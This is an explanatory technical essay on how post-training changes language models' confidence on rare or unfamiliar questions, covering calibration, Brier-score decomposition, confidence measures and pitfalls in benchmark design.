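# Telling confidence collapse from competence when language models answer unfamiliar questions

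## Why higher confidence can mean two different things

A language model answers a question by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Researchers can use those probabilities to calculate the model's confidence, a number from 0 to 1 interpreted as the probability that its answer is correct. They can also ask the model to write a percentage next to its answer, but the two numbers can disagree, so it matters which one a study used. Developers train a model further before they release it, and this often raises its confidence, even on questions about things that seldom appear in the training data. The increase can mean that the model's answers have become more accurate, or that its confidence has risen without any gain in accuracy.

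Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions about obscure people and places, and each attaches 95% confidence to every answer. The first gets 95 right and the second gets 60. Someone with an answer key can tell the models apart by scoring all 100 answers, but a user who asks one question can't, because both models report the same confidence and nothing else in the answer shows which model is more accurate.

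*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 on official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was correct 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was correct 55% of the time at a similar probability.

GPT-3.5 lacked calibration there. A model is calibrated if, at every confidence level, the share of its answers that are correct matches its confidence, so that 70% of its answers at 0.7 are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain the value of calibration by comparing two models that are both right 90% of the time. Only the model whose confidence tracks correctness gives users a way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. They also note that a model that puts 0.7 on every answer and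 is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and a note on the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, also named George W. Bush, then gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

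Post-training turns the first sort of model into the second. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model questions with good answers and train it to predict the answers word by word, much as it earlier learned to predict web pages.

The next stage, preference optimisation, trains the model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of several answers they prefer, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the pairs of compared answers, without a reward model.

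Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards scores answers with a program instead of a learned judge. The program might be a unit test for code or an exact-match check for a maths answer. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) summarises the sequence of training stages: fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and checkable rewards teach judgment.

Lambert says the Tülu 3 recipe used roughly a million fine-tuning examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Newer recipes often add on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and stronger or more specialised teacher models correct them token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Kimi K3 learned from nine teachers, and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten.

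A preference pair records which answer someone preferred, and a unit test records whether an answer passed. Neither records how confident the model was or should have been, so training on them can change its confidence without anyone intending it. Some of this change is harmless, because a base model spreads its probability over answers, further questions and stray web text, and an assistant that no longer produces the stray text will put more probability on whatever answer it gives.

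Post-training can also make a model right more often on some tasks. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pre-training unchanged. He interprets such gains as elicitation, meaning that post-training draws out ability the base model already had, though he thinks this view fits light post-training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones used at the frontier. If he is right about the light recipes, there is reason to be wary when a model becomes more confident about obscure facts, because practice at reasoning can help it make better use of what it learned but can't supply the birthplace of a minor footballer whom the training data never mentioned.

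### Unfamiliar questions

An out-of-distribution query is a question unlike those the model was trained or tuned on, in topic, form or date. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested the language models BERT and RoBERTa on the kind of data they had been tuned for and on harder data from elsewhere. Desai and Durrett included the harder data because it contains more examples about which a model should be uncertain.

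Overconfidence does more damage on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, which a model mostly gets right. The model is often wrong on unfamiliar questions, and low confidence may be the only warning a user or a monitoring system gets.

Outside researchers can't easily measure how unlike the training data a question is, since most developers don't publish the data. They therefore use rare queries, meaning questions about things that seldom appear in the data, and estimate rarity from public popularity. In *The Alignment Paradox*, for instance, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. This gives a numerical estimate of rarity, but rarity is only one way a question can be out of distribution, since a question about last week's news can be very popular and still be unlike the training data.

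### What counts as earned

So the question is this: when confidence rises after post-training, how much of the rise is earned by accuracy?

In a competence gain, confidence rises because the model answers more questions correctly or because it better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The second can happen without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 60 right. After further training it still gets 60 right, but it now assigns 0.9 to 60 of its answers, of which 54 are correct, and 0.15 to the other 40, of which 6 are correct. Its confidence in the first group has risen by 30 percentage points, and the rise is justified because 90% of those answers are correct.

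In the other case, confidence collapse, confidence moves towards certainty on right and wrong answers alike, without a matching gain in accuracy. If the same model had instead become 0.95 confident in all 100 answers and still got 60 right, it would match the second model from the opening example. Its old confidence of 0.6 gave users a reason to check its answers, but at 0.95 they would see little need to.

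The same training run can produce both, on different questions. Here is an invented case:

| Questions | Mean confidence, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on well-known subjects | 0.80, then 0.95 | 80, then 95 |
| 100 on obscure subjects | 0.30, then 0.90 | 30, then 30 |
| All 200 together | 0.55, then 0.925 | 110, then 125 |

On the well-known subjects, the model's accuracy rose as much as its confidence, but on the obscure ones its confidence rose with no gain in accuracy. The pooled row shows confidence up by 37.5 points and accuracy up by 7.5, which describes neither group. If well-known subjects had made up nine tenths of the test, as they easily might in an ordinary benchmark, the pooled row would have shown a much smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, even though the model did just as badly on the obscure questions.

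It can also matter when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found that one maths model trained by reinforcement learning had misleading confidence before it began to reason and useful confidence once it had finished. Post-training therefore doesn't uniformly make confidence more or less reliable.

### Why the methods come from weather forecasting

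Nobody can check a single forecast of a 30% chance of rain, because it allows for both rain and no rain. But forecasters issue such forecasts every day and soon learn the outcomes, so after a few hundred days anyone can look up how often it rained when the forecast was 30%. Few other professions have had so many stated probabilities and such prompt answers, and meteorologists were debating how to grade forecasts long before language models existed. We can check a language model the same way by giving it questions with known answers and counting how often it is correct at each level of confidence.

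The classic paper is *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier was concerned that grading schemes tempted forecasters to give whichever forecast would score best, which is often easier to work out than the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything but an honest estimate. He proposed averaging the squared difference between forecast and outcome over all occasions, which is essentially what is now called the Brier score.

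Brier's example uses ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. He counted the squared gap twice, once for "rain" and once for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. (The version now usual for right-or-wrong answers counts it once, which halves every figure here.) The ten forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another could have scored no better than 0.42, by saying 30% every time. Choosing 30% takes hindsight, however, and always forecasting a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.44.

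A forecaster who noticed that most days were dry and gave a 0% chance of rain on all ten occasions would have been right seven times but scored 0.60, clearly worse than the score for saying 30% every time. Brier wrote that a forecaster who hopes to beat the system with only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, is "fooling nobody but himself". The second model from the opening example has the same problem. With 95% confidence on every answer and 60 right, it scores 0.725 on Brier's scale. With 60% confidence on every answer, it would have scored 0.48 with the same number right.

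Caution is not a virtue in itself. Brier thought the most useful forecasts were generally those with probabilities near 0 or 1, and his score rewards a forecaster who gives such probabilities and turns out to be right. He also compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies over a longer series of 85 forecasts, and found that the two were related but that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale. Brier attributed some of the early criticism of the score to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much certainty.

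The analogy has one weakness. Two forecasters in the same town face the same share of rainy days, but two models that answer the same questions get different shares right, and post-training can change that share as well as the confidence. A raw score therefore combines both changes, and separating them requires the decomposition of the Brier score that meteorologists later worked out.

### An early public case: GPT-4

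The best-known early evidence that post-training can damage calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report plots calibration for the base model and the post-trained model on the same part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each plot groups the answer options by the probability the model gave them and shows the share of each group that was correct, so a calibrated model follows the diagonal. OpenAI described the base model as highly calibrated and wrote that post-training hurt calibration significantly.

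Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI noted that the base and RLHF models did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions of the exams it tried. Together with the plots, this looks a lot like confidence collapse, since the probabilities changed without a change in average exam results. It isn't proof, because the exams and the MMLU questions were different sets, and the plots cover all four options for each question rather than only the one the model would have picked. MMLU also wasn't a test of rare facts. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, OpenAI saw large improvements after RLHF, so the same post-training damaged calibration on one test and raised accuracy on another.

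The plots also did not separate the stages of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later compared these stages in one small model family and found that the version with DPO was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. Huang and colleagues tested five pairs of models on obscure facts. After post-training, the models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors (wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95), and accuracy was lower in every pair.

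Developers have mostly stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but no report included a calibration figure.

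## Choosing the questions, the confidence measure and the grading

Few calibration figures have been published, so anyone comparing a base model with its post-trained version has to build a test, and its design can change the result a lot. Huang and colleagues found that one Mistral model's rate of confident errors was 13.2% on a pilot set of 2,000 questions and 7.25% on their full set of 22,267. The pilot set favoured well-known subjects, and its answers were shorter. Huang and colleagues think the length mattered, because their confidence measure tends to fall as answers get longer.

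### Finding questions about obscure subjects

Questions about obscure subjects usually come from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). The paper drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database that links a subject to an object through a relation, such as a film to its director. It used a question template for each of 16 relations and recorded every subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. PopQA was built this way because famous subjects dominate older question sets.

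Page views only approximate how often a subject appears in the training data. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested this approximation on OLMo, a model family with public training data. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens, then compared the counts with page views. The rank correlation (1 if both put the subjects in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated) averaged 0.76. But their sample included only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned subjects of each type. Among the least-mentioned subjects, the correlation was 0.10 overall and about zero for people and places.

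So page views can separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but a footballer with 50 views a month isn't reliably rarer in the training data than one with 200. Other public proxies would sort many subjects differently. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.35 between page views and how often a name occurs in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting page views at the end of 2024, where OLMo's training data end, because a subject, such as their example of Greenland, can become popular too late for the training data to reflect it.

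A question about an obscure subject can still be easy. In experiments on PopQA, models could guess some relations without having memorised the fact. A person's name often suggests their nationality, and when a relation has few possible answers, the most common one ("red" for a colour, say) is often right. Questions about directors and authors offer fewer such clues, so it helps to report each relation separately.

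The popularity of the answer also matters. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when the models picked a very popular option, their accuracy fell sharply but their confidence stayed high. A researcher who sorted the questions only by subject would miss this pattern.

Other kinds of unfamiliar question test other things:

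- **Events after the training cutoff** (the date at which the training data end) test whether confidence falls when the model has no memory to draw on. Some guesses will still be right, because the holder of an office last year often holds it this year. Researchers also have to check the cutoff of both versions, since post-training may include newer text.
- **New domains** test whether calibration carries over from the material that developers tuned the model on. Desai and Durrett's harder data were of this kind. The domain may be new only to post-training, because the base model may have read a great deal about it.
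- **Invented entities** test whether a model will make up facts about something that doesn't exist. Every specific answer is wrong, so a model that doubts everything gets a perfect result. The test needs real obscure subjects mixed in, to catch a model that simply rejects unfamiliar names.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, came close to the last kind with 50 "unknowable" multiple-choice questions. One asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models tended to report 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they were correct far more often than that. Perhaps some of the options were more plausible than others. Either way, a researcher can't assume the success rate of guessing and has to measure it.

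### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Another question from the same benchmark asks for the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, which is hard even though the book is very famous. A question about which country a tiny Polish village is in may be easy because the village's name hints at the answer, despite the obscure subject. In most test sets, though, obscure questions are also the hard ones. This is a problem because difficulty alone can make a model overconfident.

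*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty but keeps the topic the same. Each of its 808 questions gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. US life tables supply the true probability. Getting within 20 years is fairly easy and getting within one year is mostly luck, but the subject is equally familiar in both cases.

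Across 11 models, stated confidence averaged 34.2% on the one-year questions, where the true probability was 9.6%. On the 20-year questions it averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long known in people and call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence responds to difficulty, but not enough. From the easiest questions to the hardest, the true probability fell by 82 percentage points and confidence by only 46.

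Each 10-point increase in difficulty added about 7 points of overconfidence on average for the six chat models, but less than 2 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

A model may therefore be overconfident on rare questions even if rarity has no effect of its own. To test whether it has one, researchers can compare rare questions with equally hard questions about famous subjects. Suppose a model gets 30% right in both groups. If its average confidence is 60% in both, it is overconfident by 30 points either way, and rarity has added nothing. If its confidence is 60% on the famous subjects and 80% on the obscure ones, difficulty doesn't explain the extra 20 points. Researchers should match the groups using another model's answers or a separate sample, because picking the individual questions that this model happened to miss would build its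 errors into the test.

### Ways to measure confidence

Another problem is that language models assign probabilities to strings of tokens, not meanings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. It might answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", which mean the same thing but have separate probabilities.

This example uses invented numbers and treats each word as one token. The model starts its answer with "Paris" with probability 0.50, "It's" with probability 0.40 and "Lyon" with probability 0.10. After "It's", the next word is "Paris" with probability 0.90 and "Lyon" with probability 0.10. The four complete answers are therefore "Paris" (0.50), "It's Paris" (0.36), "Lyon" (0.10) and "It's Lyon" (0.04).

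| Measure | When the answer is "Paris" | When the answer is "It's Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Whole-sequence probability | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean token probability | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Expected share of samples meaning Paris | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The same model, giving the same answer to the same question, gets a confidence anywhere from 0.36 to 0.90.

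**Answer-token probability** works best on multiple-choice tests, where a single letter is the whole answer. Researchers usually rescale the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1. The measure is less suitable for chat models that open with "Sure" or "Certainly". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) mentions this habit as one reason first-token probabilities match accuracy poorly. The measure is also unreliable when a model reasons before answering. Michael and colleagues point out that once the model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the letter C is very likely to follow. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) makes the same point about maths problems, where the answer tokens can be highly probable even after wrong reasoning.

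**Whole-sequence probability** multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which gives the probability that the model will produce exactly this text. An answer's probability is therefore split among its possible wordings, and the product shrinks as the text gets longer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such a product depends on how many tokens the researcher counts as well as on their probabilities, so it's hard to tell which of the two makes a score useful.

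**Agreement among samples** is a confidence measure that does not depend on wording. The model answers the same question several times, and the researchers group the answers by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) puts two answers in one group if each implies the other, then calculates how widely the probability is spread over the groups. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses a helper model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, and takes the share of replies in the largest group as the confidence. This share is easier to compare with accuracy than the spread is, because share and accuracy both run from 0 to 1.

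*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four confidence measures on 685,000 saved responses to science and maths questions. Only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated. Measuring agreement takes a lot of computation, and ten samples can only give confidence in steps of 0.1. Agreement also depends on the randomness setting, because a model that always picks its most probable token will give the same answer every time. The questions in the study needed long answers with several steps, where separate attempts can go wrong in different ways. The result may not hold for obscure facts, where a model may give the same wrong name each time.

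**Stated confidence** is the percentage a model gives when asked how confident it is. It is available even when the developer hides the token probabilities, and it's one of the few measures a user can see. But models favour round numbers. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the chat models' figures were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

Stated confidence also depends on how the question is framed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models the same answers in two ways, as the model's own reply and as a suggestion from the user. Stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checks for wording effects with just two questions, one asking for the probability that an answer is correct and the other for the probability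 that it's incorrect. The two probabilities should add up to 100%.

For a related measure, P(True), researchers ask the model whether a given answer is true and take the probability of the token "True". This avoids the round numbers, but the result is still sensitive to framing. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test, P(True) was 16 points higher for the model's own answers.

**Probes** are small classifiers that predict whether a model's answer is correct, using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Training a probe requires access to those activations and a set of graded answers. The resulting score is the probe's confidence, and it may draw on information that never affects what the model writes. Base and post-trained models usually need separate probes, so a difference between their scores may only mean that one probe was better. A probe trained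 on familiar questions can also fail on unfamiliar ones, so researchers should test it on subjects and relations left out of its training.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another.

### Why a geometric mean is not a probability of being correct

The geometric mean token probability needs a closer look, because Huang and colleagues' confident-error counts depend on it. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, it is

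(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*T*).

Taking the root gives a kind of average probability per token, so long answers don't score low merely because they are long. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) notes that length-normalised likelihood, the same idea on a logarithmic scale, reflects only how likely the model is to generate a sequence.

The geometric mean isn't even a probability of generating the sequence. In the Paris example, the four possible answers have geometric means of 0.50, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.20, which add up to 1.4. The probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't add up to more than 1.

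Rare names make this worse. Huang and colleagues point out that tokenisers split them into several pieces, so the measure can inflate confidence on the questions that matter here. Suppose a model guesses a four-token surname. The first token has a probability of 0.30, and the other three are nearly certain because there's only one likely way to finish the name. The whole name has a probability of about 0.30, but the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.30^(1/4), or 0.74. With a threshold of 0.95, a one-token answer needs a probability of 0.95 to count as confident, while a four-token answer needs only 0.81 for the whole name.

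Full sentences can have the opposite effect, because they contain filler words that the model could easily have phrased differently. Huang and colleagues found an example in a Mistral model. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers grew from about three tokens to roughly ten to twelve, and its confident errors fell from 186 to 13. Yet its probabilities for the first token had become more concentrated, which suggests that it hadn't become more cautious. Someone who looked only at the geometric mean would have concluded that fine-tuning had nearly eliminated confident errors.

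The geometric mean can be useful for ranking answers of similar length, and Huang and colleagues' main prompts keep most answers short by asking for only the name. A geometric mean of 0.95 doesn't mean that the model puts the chance of being right at 95%, but researchers can recalibrate the measure by replacing each value with the accuracy they observe among answers with that value.

### Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

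For a fair comparison, researchers first give every model the same questions, word for word, and save one answer from each model to each question. They can then calculate every token-based measure from those answers, so a difference between measures can't come from different replies. Müller and colleagues built their benchmark this way.

Prompts are harder to keep equal because assistants normally receive questions inside a chat template, a format that base models have not been trained on. The template is a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore tested the base model with a plain prompt, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with the chat template. Comparing the two models on the plain prompt shows the effect of post-training, while comparing the post-trained model's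 two results mainly shows the effect of format. In their test, post-training caused most of the loss of calibration and the template added to it.

Huang and colleagues also used three set-ups. They describe the plain prompts for the two models as identical, but in their published templates the base model gets two worked examples (the author of *1984* and the capital of France) and an instruction to answer with only the name, while the post-trained model gets neither. The comparison therefore changes both the prompt and the model, which weakens the control. Giving both models the instruction and the examples would fix this.

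The grader has to treat short and long replies alike. The original PopQA rule marks a reply correct if any part of it matches an accepted answer. This favours a base model that gives several names in one reply, as Llama did when it named George W. Bush and then John McCain. Huang and colleagues instead isolated the answer, removed phrases such as "Sure, the answer is", and compared the rest with every name Wikidata lists for the right answer.

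Two annotators then audited 500 of the answers this grader had counted as confident errors, and confirmed 493. One of the doubtful cases was "Woodstock" as Winston Churchill's birthplace, where the expected answer was Blenheim Palace, which is in Woodstock. The audit is good evidence that the confident errors were real. It doesn't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepted, because the annotators saw only answers the grader had rejected.

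Grading mistakes matter more when a model is usually right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* used 100 trivia questions. Rechecking showed that four of DeepSeek Flash's apparent errors and three of Claude Sonnet 5's were correct answers, and one question, on the origin of French fries, was removed because its answer is disputed. If a model appears to miss 10 questions out of 100 and four of those are grading mistakes, 40% of its apparent errors are actually correct answers. Many of these would also look like confident errors, since the model had good reason to be confident.

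The accuracy figures in Huang and colleagues' paper also conflict. The main table shows accuracy falling after post-training in all five pairs, with Mistral-7B dropping from 52.3% to 41.6%. The breakdown by question set shows accuracy rising for every model listed, with Mistral-7B going from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Confident errors increase in both tables, so the fall in accuracy is much less certain than the increase in confident errors. If accuracy rose, some of the extra confidence may have been justified.

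### Refusals and hedges

Post-training often teaches a model to decline questions, so the rule for grading refusals can affect the post-trained model's score much more than the base model's. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions and gets 54 right. Its post-trained version refuses 40 of them, answers the other 60 and gets the same 54 right. If the researchers leave out refusals, accuracy rises from 54% to 90% without any additional correct answers.

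ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoid this by scoring a refusal as a randomly chosen option with 25% confidence. On a four-option question, the expected Brier score (on the usual scale from 0 to 1) is then 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. This is what an honest guesser would get. They reject exclusion because it would flatter the models that refuse most often on hard questions. One drawback is that most refusals on their word-recall questions were about copyright, and the rule treats these as ignorance.

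Michael and colleagues excluded 54 hedged answers, such as "maybe", because their published plan had no rule for them and they didn't want to invent one after seeing the data. They also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which shrank one set of law-school admission questions from 230 to 86. This rule was consistent, but the remaining 86 questions may not be typical of the original 230.

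The 25% rule doesn't work for open questions, which have no fixed number of options. Scoring a refusal as a wrong answer with zero confidence would be worse, because its squared error would be zero, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect Brier score. A better option is the prompt in *I-CALM* (2026), which lets the model write "I don't know" but then asks for its best guess and its confidence in that guess. Researchers can grade the guess like any other answer and report the refusal rate separately. If the model hedges, they can grade the answer it settles on and record that it hedged. Choosing the rule before anyone sees the results matters most.

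### The pooling error

Suppose a test has 100 questions on well-known subjects and 100 on obscure ones, and the two groups are analyzed separately. The model gives every answer in the first group a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right. It gives every answer in the second group 0.4 and gets 40 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies within a group, so it can't help anyone tell which of that group's answers are wrong.

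Resolution puts a number on this. It is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence level and the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct. In the well-known stratum both are 0.9, so resolution is zero. In the obscure stratum both are 0.4, so it's zero again. If a researcher pools the two, the base rate becomes 0.65 and resolution becomes

½ × (0.9 − 0.65)² + ½ × (0.4 − 0.65)² = 0.0625.

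That's more than a quarter of 0.2275, the highest resolution possible with this base rate, and all of it comes from the difference between the strata.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, found the same error in weather forecasting. They imagined two islands, one warmer than the other, where day-to-day weather is unpredictable. Each island's forecasts are random draws from its own climate, so they have no skill. They simulated 40,000 days per island, pooled the results and calculated standard skill scores for forecasts that the temperature would be above zero. The scores were positive, and they increased as the temperature difference between the islands grew.

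For a language model, the pooled figure can still be useful, because a user who asks about many subjects benefits if confidence is lower on the obscure ones. But a table of page views could provide much the same warning, and the pooled figure can't show whether the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers about obscure subjects.

Pooling can also make post-training look better than it was. Suppose that before post-training the model had answered 70% of the well-known questions correctly, with a constant confidence of 0.7, and that nothing changed on the obscure ones. Pooled resolution would then have nearly tripled, from 0.0225 to 0.0625. The model would have become more accurate on well-known questions, but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones within either stratum.

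Hamill and Juras advise analysing each climate separately. For a single number, they suggest calculating the score within each group and then averaging, giving larger groups more weight. The same applies to strata of questions, as long as each has enough questions to give a stable result.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

Checking a model's confidence only on its known mistakes is misleading. Similarly, someone who always predicts disaster will look good if people check only the forecasts that came before disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this problem with 10,000 simulated cases. It compares a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the good forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among the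 largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12.

The same thing happens with wrong answers. A model that answers 1,000 questions with 0.9 confidence and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated, but a researcher who looks only at the 100 errors may call it badly overconfident. A second model that gives the same answers with 0.1 confidence would look far better on those errors, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.81. Over all 1,000 answers, the first model does better, scoring 0.09 against 0.73.

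Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For a language model, this means taking every answer above some confidence level, right or wrong, and finding the share that are wrong. Users need this share to know how far to trust a confident answer. In Huang and colleagues' main results for Mistral-7B, the number of confident errors rose 14-fold after post-training. The model also gave many more confident answers that were right, so the share that were wrong rose less, but still about sixfold, from 4% to 25%.

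Huang and colleagues also resampled the confident errors of post-trained models and found that the same wrong name recurred in 68.4% of cases. This alone doesn't show that agreement among samples is a bad measure, because confident right answers would presumably recur too. Showing that requires comparing right and wrong answers, which they also did. User complaints have the same defect as a collection of known errors, since people mostly complain about mistakes they have noticed.

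## Splitting the Brier score into reliability error, resolution and uncertainty

The share of confident answers that are wrong describes a model at one confidence level. The Brier score covers every answer at every level, and researchers can split it into parts that show whether higher confidence came with better information. For answers that are either right or wrong, the score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

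*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

The sum runs over all *N* answers, *p* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. An answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum if it's right and 0.9025 if it's wrong, so one such error adds as much as 361 correct answers at the same confidence.

### Why honest reporting gives the best score

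A little algebra shows that the score rewards honesty, as Brier intended. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has probability *q* of being right but reports *p*. The score the forecaster should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The report *p* doesn't affect *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals the belief *q*. Any other report worsens the expected score by (*p* − *q*)². Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect a score of 0.24 by reporting 0.6 and 0.3625 by reporting 0.95. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the honest report gets the best expected value.

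Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give the example of the linear score, which averages the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.6, the expected linear score is 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1, where lower is better. The linear score therefore rewards rounding every belief above one half up to certainty, which makes it unsuitable for checking a language model for overconfidence.

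Propriety only protects against misreporting, though. If the belief *q* is itself wrong, even an honest forecaster gets a poor score. To find out how much of a poor score comes from badly chosen confidences, researchers need to compare those confidences with the observed accuracy.

### Deriving the three terms

The rest of the calculation is easier to follow with an example. Suppose a base model answers 1,000 rare questions and uses only three confidence levels:

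- 0.2 on 500 answers, of which 100 are right
- 0.5 on 300 answers, of which 150 are right
- 0.8 on 200 answers, of which 160 are right

The squared errors total 80, 75 and 32 in the three groups, so the Brier score is 187/1,000, or 0.1870. The model gets 410 answers right, so the base rate is 0.41.

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to split such a score into three terms. His derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter one, which scores the same answers with three different sets of confidences:

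- *p*, the confidences the model issued
- *q*, the recalibrated confidences, which replace each issued value with the accuracy observed at that value
- *r*, the base rate, which is the same number for every answer

Write *B*(*p*), *B*(*q*) and *B*(*r*) for the three Brier scores. Then

*B*(*p*) = [*B*(*p*) − *B*(*q*)] − [*B*(*r*) − *B*(*q*)] + *B*(*r*).

This identity holds for any three numbers, because everything on the right cancels except *B*(*p*). It is useful because *B*(*p*) − *B*(*q*) is the reliability error, *B*(*r*) − *B*(*q*) is the resolution, and *B*(*r*) is the uncertainty.

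Murphy's formulas follow from the algebra that showed why honesty pays. Take a group of *n*ₖ answers that all have confidence *P*ₖ, and let *a*ₖ be the share of them that are right. With observed accuracy in place of belief, the group's average squared error is

*a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ) + (*P*ₖ − *a*ₖ)².

Recalibration sets the confidence equal to *a*ₖ, which removes the squared gap and leaves *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ). Giving the group the base rate *ō* instead makes the squared gap (*ō* − *a*ₖ)². Subtracting and averaging over the groups, with each weighted by its share of the answers, gives

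reliability error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*P*ₖ − *a*ₖ)²

resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*a*ₖ − *ō*)²

uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

and the Brier score is reliability error − resolution + uncertainty.

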